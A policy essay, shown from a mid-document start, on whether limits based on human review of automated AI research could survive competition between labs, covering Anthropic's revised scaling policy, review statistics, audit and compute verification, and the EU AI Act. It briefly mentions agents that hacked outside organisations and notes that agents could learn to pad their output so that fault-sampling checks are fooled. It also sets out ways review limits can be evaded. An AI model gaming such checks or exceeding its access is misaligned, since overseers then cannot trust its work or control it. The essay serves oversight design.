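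The broadest evidence of this kind is the employees' letter of July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures on the first day and later passed 1,300. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed it, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026).

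Despite what its title might suggest, the letter calls only for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now. It doesn't propose human review as the measure of a safe pace, so its signatories could consistently support a cap on computing power and reject a review-based limit. They also accept the premise of the racing argument, that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

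Signing a letter requires little of the signer, especially when the letter calls on someone else to act. It could still change what laboratories choose in the second game, though not in the first. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. If the letter raises each laboratory's estimate of p from 40% to 60%, restraint becomes the better choice in the second game.

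Pachocki has gone further than the letter. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote in a September essay that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as saying he expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards. OpenAI's two-week halt to some training after the July incident is one such slowdown.

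### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The best-documented case of competition weakening restraint is at Anthropic. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

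On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that with a plan it will follow whatever other developers do, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to follow alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

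Anthropic also says that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before any pause had put it behind a less careful rival, because it expected competitive pressure to make the promise harmful. Developers could abandon a review-based limit for the same reason, before any of them had fallen behind.

Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons other than competition. Its capability levels turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't establish whether they were dangerous, and by the time slower studies finished, stronger models were available. It also says that Washington had turned against regulation, and that a company acting alone might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. On the last point, it cites a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable states, which says the highest level of security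 is "currently not possible".

The competitive reason applies in full to a limit based on review, but those other reasons apply only partly. A laboratory can make its agents wait without a government's help, and it can count the results that nobody has read. It can't as easily tell whether reviewers read the rest carefully, so some of the ambiguity would remain.

Anthropic's policy still includes some promises to delay development, but they depend on its rivals. If Anthropic clearly leads, it will hold back development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the temptation to skip review would be strongest. For automated research,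 Anthropic plans under the policy to keep records of all critical development work and have AI review them, which doesn't require the agents to wait.

Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some even said no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. If rivals draw the same conclusion, the change also did some damage to the trust that restraint requires.

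The criticism grew in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center also objects to Anthropic presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

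The statement is evidence about Anthropic's reputation rather than its motives. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement appeared the day before the company's shares went on sale, and that the sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion. Public criticism of a weakened pledge evidently didn't deter enough investors to hurt the sale. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei had defended the company in October by saying that it held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. That was real restraint in a competitive market, but a laboratory can continue its research while it delays a release.

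### Review as a formality

Competition could also leave the rule formally in place but make it ineffective. The LeadDev survey that Kerner describes gives some idea of how this looks in ordinary software. Of its 377 respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review.

People mostly remain in the process despite that figure. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of them gave both answers.

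The quality of human review is less reassuring. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 58% said they grasped the intent of a change but not every detail. Just 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. Firms may not notice if review stops working, since only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach customers.

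None of these figures shows that competition is the cause. Engineers at a monopoly would also skim if its agents wrote too much code. The company in He and colleagues' study is a better example of pressure from management, because its managers ordered a doubling of output and the share of changes that a person reviewed then fell. But He and colleagues don't say whether a rival prompted the order.

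A review-based limit in a laboratory would probably erode first through lower review standards, because a team can cut careful review from four hours to one without telling anybody. Anthropic, by contrast, had to publish a new policy to drop its promise to pause.

### What skipping review costs the racer

The laboratories are more likely to be in the second game if failures are expensive. Nobody appears to have estimated the cost of the failures that review would have caught, so the evidence is indirect.

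Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July incident forced the company to pause its own model training. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also decided not to go public this year while it continues its safety work. Both decisions are expensive for a company competing with rivals. More review may not have avoided the expense, because staff saw early signs of the agents' behaviour and let the work continue.

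Amodei describes the economic damage from the incident as minimal, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even then, most of the damage would fall on people outside the laboratory. A laboratory that considers only its own profits would ignore the damage to others, and could rationally skip review that would leave society much better off overall.

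Courts could change this. Suppose racing against a restrained rival earns a laboratory 4 but does 2 worth of damage to outsiders. If courts make the laboratory pay for that damage, its payoff falls to 2, which moves it from the first game to the second. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that AI companies already face lawsuits over loss of control. It is too early to know how much these will cost. The threat of damages would also deter a company too little if it expected an uninsurable disaster to bankrupt it anyway.

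### China and the limits of an American agreement

An agreement among American laboratories might not last if they expected a Chinese one to overtake them. Investors also have a lot at stake, since roughly 40% of the US stock market depends on the story of AI's growth, according to Axios.

Governments began talking about this in autumn 2026. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account, AI should always remain under human control.

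A phrase like that could cover human review of research, or almost anything else. The talks don't limit anyone's research, but they make an agreement a little more plausible, and a channel for incidents might help each side learn what the other is doing.

Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and compares this slowdown to treaties that capped missiles but left each side with a deterrent. The comparison is weaker if AI progress feeds on itself, because a small difference in speed could then become a large lead.

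Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed in their interview with Patel that America should stop antagonising China if it will eventually need a treaty. In the second game's terms, hostility lowers p on both sides.

### Failing is different from being wrong

Whether the limit will survive competition is a separate question from whether laboratories should have one. In the first game, the limit collapses even though both laboratories would be better off with it. That is a reason to look for an enforceable agreement or a law, not evidence that review was a bad way to set the pace. A limit could also survive and be a mistake, if reviewers caught almost nothing while patients waited for treatments.

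The prediction affects whether one laboratory should act alone. If Anthropic is right that the least careful developers would take over, a careful one could make the world less safe by stopping. This is a serious argument, but every laboratory that thinks well of itself can use it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warns of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The argument also depends on the leader actually being more careful than whoever replaces it. When rivals are about equally careful, losing the lead does the public rather little harm, even if it hurts the laboratory a great deal.

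The prediction could also be self-fulfilling. In the second game, a laboratory that constantly hears that nobody will hold back has good reason not to hold back either.

What is good for laboratories may not be good for everyone else. Each laboratory's payoff of 3 from mutual restraint could come partly from safer research and partly from less competition. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warning that government intervention might mainly protect incumbents' profits. Agreements between competitors to slow down may also break competition law, and Amodei says that some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. His second essay therefore proposes a speed limit as one of its principles for legislation, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A law that applied to every frontier developer would remove the advantage of racing, at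 least within one country.

### What one laboratory can do alone

Anthropic says that a unilateral pause is achievable immediately but "accomplishes much less", because it mainly changes who is in front. How much less depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose two laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. If one eliminates its risk, the combined risk falls from 19% to 10%. With five such laboratories, it falls only from 41% to 34%. If the danger comes only from the most advanced laboratory, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a laboratory that slows down and loses the lead may barely reduce the danger.

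A laboratory that is ahead can slow down for a while without being overtaken. With a three-month lead, it can work at half speed for six months before an unrestrained rival catches up, or at a tenth of full speed for a little over three months. Anthropic's 14-day waits would total 84 days over the six generations of models that Häggström imagines, which just fits within a three-month lead. That may be why the company could adopt them alone.

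A narrower limit would be much easier to sustain. If a laboratory requires full review only for results that feed into hard-to-reverse decisions, such as letting a new model train its successor, a rival gains little by skipping that review. This works until there are more of those results than the staff can review. The fictitious laboratory's staff can carefully review 10% of its results now, but if output grows 3.3-fold in a year, the same staff will manage only 3%.

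Other laboratories might also follow. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. When Amodei committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Neither step required a laboratory to fall behind, so these examples are weak evidence that rivals would copy a limit that did. But rivals would have no reason to match a limit they couldn't verify, and evaluators with that access could tell them whether a laboratory was keeping to it.

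## How would a limit based on review work in practice?

Rivals can match a limit only if somebody has written down what it requires. A laboratory setting a review-based limit would have to decide which work waits for review, how well reviewers must understand it, who measures their capacity, and what happens to the results they can't get to.

### Which work has to wait

Under the strictest rule, every code change and every result would wait until a person had examined it. A looser rule would cover only what goes into training a model, such as a new dataset or training method, so agents could build a tool for drawing graphs without review. The loosest rule would apply only between models, when people would review the results the next model depends on before training it. Anthropic's 14-day wait comes at roughly this point, although it ends after 14 days whether or not anyone has reviewed the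 results.

A rule that covers only training is hard to apply because the laboratory has to know what each result influenced. If an agent reads an unreviewed finding and uses it to choose its next experiment, it has built on that finding, even if the final training code never mentions it. Agents that share a forum do this all the time. Stopping them from reading one another's unreviewed work would prevent this, but might slow research more than the review itself would.

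In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed a red line similar to the loosest rule, under which no AI system should improve itself or another AI system without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains unclear what makes such approval meaningful. An executive could approve a training run by signing a form, or a team could approve it after spending three weeks reading the research behind it.

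### What a reviewer has to understand

Clymer and colleagues tried to fill that gap after a two-day workshop with 20 experts. They recommend four minimum safeguards. The first is that by the time agents automate most of a laboratory's research and engineering, its people should "thoroughly understand the safety-critical details" of how they train their systems, design safeguards, and run experiments to assess risk. Developers also shouldn't rely on AI to judge safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust it.

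By the paper's definition, a laboratory reaches that point when giving up its agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic may have passed it by March 2026, when its research staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Even if that estimate was too high, any gain above twofold would be enough, assuming that losing half the staff would halve output.

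The other safeguards are tools to detect agents misusing computing power, rapid disclosure of catastrophic risks to the developer's home government, and security strong enough to prevent theft of critical AI software. The disclosure and security safeguards should be in place before agents can quickly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help.

Clymer and colleagues call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They describe what developers should understand but don't require research to wait until developers understand it, so a laboratory would have to add that rule itself. It would also need to start early, because Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare.

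A standard based on understanding is harder to enforce than one based on hours. A laboratory could ask a reviewer to predict, without AI help, what a slightly different experiment would show, and then run that experiment. If reviewers predict no better than colleagues who never saw the work, they probably reviewed it in name only. Doing this for every result would take far too long, but the laboratory could do it for a few each week, much like the audits of understanding that Bodkin and colleagues propose.

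### Who measures capacity, and what happens to the excess

Lowering the standard of care raises review capacity on paper, so the person who sets the standard shouldn't also be responsible for research output. Planting errors in the work under review would help enforce the standard. If reviewers found fewer than, say, 80% of them, the laboratory would have to allow more time per result, which would reduce the permitted output.

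Governments could set the standard instead. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI, to write guidelines that include required levels of human oversight during automated research. IFP doesn't suggest what those levels should be. It says research automation doesn't yet justify putting such guidelines into effect, and thinks their main value is in making government and industry plan ahead.

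The fictitious laboratory can review 2,000 of its 20,000 weekly results. If it puts the rest in a queue, the backlog after a year would be 936,000 results, which would take nine years to review at that rate. Most of them would be obsolete long before anyone read them.

The laboratory could instead let its agents submit only their best 2,000 results. But an error can make a result look good, for instance if test questions leaked into the training data. Suppose 5% of all results are wrong, and wrong results are three times as likely to be selected. Then about 14% of the submissions are wrong. If a careful review catches 80% of those, about 3% of the approved results are still wrong. Selecting results at random would reduce that to about 1%, but leave most of the agents' best work unreviewed.

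Slowing the agents avoids both problems and frees computing power. IFP's version of pacing would also shift resources to safer work, but with different triggers. Its illustrative triggers include an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method, people using an AI system to make an effective biological weapon cheaply, a series of incidents with misaligned AI that together cause a certain amount of harm, and capabilities improving faster than a set speed.

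None of those triggers depends on whether people understand the research. A laboratory could add one that does, such as a review backlog of more than four weeks' work. This would slow the agents before the backlog grew too large to clear, and it would be much easier to measure than most of IFP's examples.

### Three versions of the limit

The example of the fictitious laboratory illustrates roughly how burdensome different rules would be. As before, 5% of its results are wrong and careful review catches 80% of those. Suppose also that it trains a successor model every 13 weeks, and that each successor depends on 6,000 of the 260,000 results its agents produce in that time.

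| What people review | Research speed | Wrong results in use | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | A tenth of full speed | About 1% | Combine many results into one |
| Decisions that are hard to reverse | About 80% of full speed, or nearly full speed if review starts early | About 1% of those behind the decision, 5% of the rest | Call a new model an update |
| A random sample, with a halt if there are too many faults | Nearly full speed between halts | About 4.9% | Review the sample carelessly |

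Reviewing everything gives the most protection, but it is so demanding that a laboratory in a competitive market would probably abandon it within months.

Reviewing the 6,000 results behind a successor takes the whole staff three weeks. If they start only when everything else is ready, each generation takes 16 weeks instead of 13. If they review results as soon as somebody proposes to use them, there is almost no delay, because the staff can review 26,000 results in 13 weeks. But if the number of results behind each successor grows 3.3-fold a year, it will exceed 26,000 after about 15 months, and the limit will start to slow research even with early review.

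The weakness of this version is that people have to recognise which decisions are hard to reverse. A rule about successor models wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from resuming its evaluations days before the Hugging Face break-in, because restarting some tests doesn't look hard to reverse.

Sampling works well for ordinary quality control. Suppose people check 500 random results a week, which takes a quarter of their time. In a normal week they find about 20 errors, and if the error rate doubles, they find about 40. If research halts whenever they find 30 or more, they would catch the doubling within a week about 96% of the time, with a false alarm roughly once a year.

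A limit based on review works badly for rare, dangerous flaws. If one result in 10,000 has such a flaw, the agents produce two flawed results a week, and reviewers have only about a 4% chance of catching one in a given week. On average, the laboratory would use about 50 flawed results before reviewers caught one.

The best arrangement is probably to review everything a successor model depends on and a random sample of the rest. Reviewers would check about 460 results a week for the successor and 500 for the sample, which would take a little under half of their time and leave some room for growth.

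### Getting around the rules

Teams that want to go faster will look for whatever the rule doesn't count. If the rule allows 2,000 submissions a week, they can put ten results into each one. All 20,000 results then get through, but reviewers have only 24 minutes for each. The laboratory can prevent this by counting the hours of review the work needs instead of the number of submissions.

Bundling would backfire under sampling. If 5% of results are wrong, about 40% of ten-result bundles contain at least one wrong result, so reviewers would find faults much more often. Padding would work better. If agents add 20,000 trivial but correct results to their usual output, the fault rate falls from 5% to 2.5% although the research is no better. (Agents could learn to do this by themselves if their training rewarded them for avoiding halts.)

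Relabelling is harder to prevent. If the limit covers capability research but not maintenance, a change that makes training slightly more efficient could count as either. A hundred changes that each make training 0.5% more efficient look like routine maintenance, but together they make it about 65% more efficient. Similarly, a laboratory could avoid a review of its next model by repeatedly updating the current one. A model that learns continuously might not have a separate successor to review.

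The laboratory could apply the rule to any change that affects a model's training, whatever the team calls it, and set a limit on the total improvement between reviews. Someone would then have to measure that improvement, which is possible for training efficiency but harder for judgement or honesty.

Approving work without reading it defeats every version of the limit, and under sampling it also keeps the halt from triggering. If reviewers catch 20% of errors instead of 80%, they find only about 10 a week even after the error rate has doubled, so a careless team would look better than a careful one. Planted errors can correct for this. If reviewers find only a fifth of them, the 10 real errors they found imply that the sample contained about 50.

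Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers about red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Opinions were split, and some researchers raised similar doubts. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the risk people worry about. Another participant doubted that anyone could define self-improvement well enough to ban it, since even optimising a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) might count.

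A former researcher at a frontier company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The same could be true of a limit based on review. A simple count treats a new training method and a spelling correction alike, but it leaves managers less room to argue for exceptions.

### What an outsider could check

An inspector could check whether a laboratory follows its rule by picking 20 approved results at random and asking each reviewer to explain theirs. This would be better than relying on the laboratory's records of who approved each result and when, because a reviewer who clicked a button after ten seconds can leave the page open for four hours. If a fifth of all approvals were given without real review, a sample of 20 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Even a small audit can therefore expose a widespread problem, provided that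 the reviewers can't prepare for it and the inspector understands the subject.

It is much harder to confirm that the list of results is complete. Auditors can't sample a project that the laboratory left off the list. Anthropic makes a similar point about verifying a slowdown, noting that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

Records of computing use would help, because the laboratory could be required to assign every hour of chip time to a listed result. Clymer and colleagues recommend tools for detecting misuse of computing power, which would produce much of this information. But small experiments would still be easy to hide. If the fictitious laboratory uses 10 million chip-hours a week and can't account for 1% of them, the missing hours would be enough for 200 unlisted results of average size, or many more small ones.

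Outsiders currently can't see basic data on human review at AI companies. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how often people review or intervene in different tasks, as a measure of how much these companies delegate to AI. Voluntary disclosures are patchy. Companies have little incentive to collect such data, some of it is commercially sensitive, and they may publish only what suits them.

The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe didn't settle on strong policy recommendations. Participants were most interested in transparency but disagreed about how much of it should be mandatory. Some who had worked in government said companies were quite willing to share information informally, and that strict legal duties might make them more cautious. The options in the report include legal protection for employees who report dangers and a two-tier system of disclosure, with detailed reports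 to government and general ones to the public.

IFP also wants companies to publish how often people review each type of task, but doesn't want a law to require it. It would legally require them to disclose only information about risk management, incidents and how they intend their models to behave. According to IFP, two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would not have required OpenAI to disclose the July incident. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced that month, would require developers to report critical safety incidents, including those that involve internal use, within 72 hours.

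The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed supported transparency more readily than red lines. Almost all favoured some form of it, and five clearly preferred it to fixed thresholds. Their most common suggestions were mandatory reports on progress in automating AI research, more visibility into companies' internal use of AI, and meaningful human oversight. One researcher at a frontier company thought verifying compliance with a red line would be "a nightmare".

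Publishing review rates would be a useful start, but companies could easily inflate them. A company reporting that people review 90% of its results could have excellent reviewers or exhausted ones, and the public couldn't tell which without tests of what share of errors the reviewers catch.

### Computing power is easier to limit

A power meter can give some idea of what a data centre is doing. Training usually draws more electricity than running a finished model, with large peaks when many chips work in step. IFP also describes other methods, such as rerunning a small random sample of a data centre's work to check whether it matches the operator's report. Like tax audits, these spot checks can deter cheating even though they cover only part of the work.

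None of these methods is ready for an international agreement. Operators might be able to disguise training as ordinary use, and IFP cites an optimistic estimate that barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification of AI. But an inspector can at least check a meter without learning what the laboratory discovered. Checking whether people understood a result usually means reading it, and Chinese and American laboratories are unlikely to let each other's inspectors do that.

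IFP discusses one way around the secrecy problem. A trusted AI system could inspect the confidential records, report only whether the laboratory had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. The laboratory might learn to fool it, though. Under a review-based limit, an AI would also be judging whether people had understood the research, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping people in charge.

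But a cap on computing power doesn't track people's understanding, because the same chips can train more capable models over time. IFP says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year. At that rate, a laboratory under a fixed cap could train a model next year that would take ten times as many chips today.

A laboratory could try to get the advantages of both by converting its review capacity into chip time. If people can review 2,000 results a week and the average result uses 500 chip-hours, the laboratory's limit would be a million chip-hours a week for research. Outsiders could then check its chip use. But if agents cut the average experiment to 50 chip-hours, they could produce 20,000 results a week within the same limit, ten times what people can review. Inspectors would therefore still need some access to the research, to keep checking the size of the experiments.

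Some limits on what computing is used for may never be verifiable. IFP gives the example of an agreement that allows reinforcement learning only if its aim is to improve a model's alignment. A review-based limit is a little easier to check, because an inspector can at least question the reviewers.

### What the EU AI Act reaches

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also request access to source code and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

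According to European Commission guidance, developers of the most advanced models must notify the Commission about them and must assess and mitigate systemic risks. Neither duty sets the pace of research or requires a person to read the results.

The Act also has two exemptions that matter for automated AI research. It exempts models that a developer makes and uses solely for scientific research and development, and it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Lawmakers wanted to respect the freedom of science, according to the recital published by the Future of Life Institute.

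It is unclear whether these exemptions cover a company that uses its own model to do AI research. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act most plausibly applies to internal use, unless the developer both built and uses the model solely for scientific research. The Act would still not cover work done before that internal use begins. On this reading, a company would probably struggle to claim the research exemption for a model it also sells to customers.

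Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may not cover internal use outside the EU. Its definition of putting a system into service includes a developer's own use "in the Union", and the leading American laboratories do much of their research elsewhere.

The Commission may have more influence through the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that most relevant developers have signed. Pistillo notes that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. For models that the Act covers, signatories must report how they use the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and describe in general terms how they plan to develop it over the next six months. They also agree to continue development only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. This commitment could stop a dangerous project, but a developer could find the risks acceptable even if its staff had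 read very little of the research.

The summer's incidents are now testing the scope of the law. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the agents that had hacked other organisations. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office reportedly found them insufficient.

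*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents, since both happened during testing. If they are right, the Commission will have little power over the stage at which a review-based limit would matter most.

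Even with clear authority, the AI Office would need people who can follow the research. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A staff of 160 would be less than half the number of reviewers at the fictitious laboratory, and it would have to supervise every developer in the European market.
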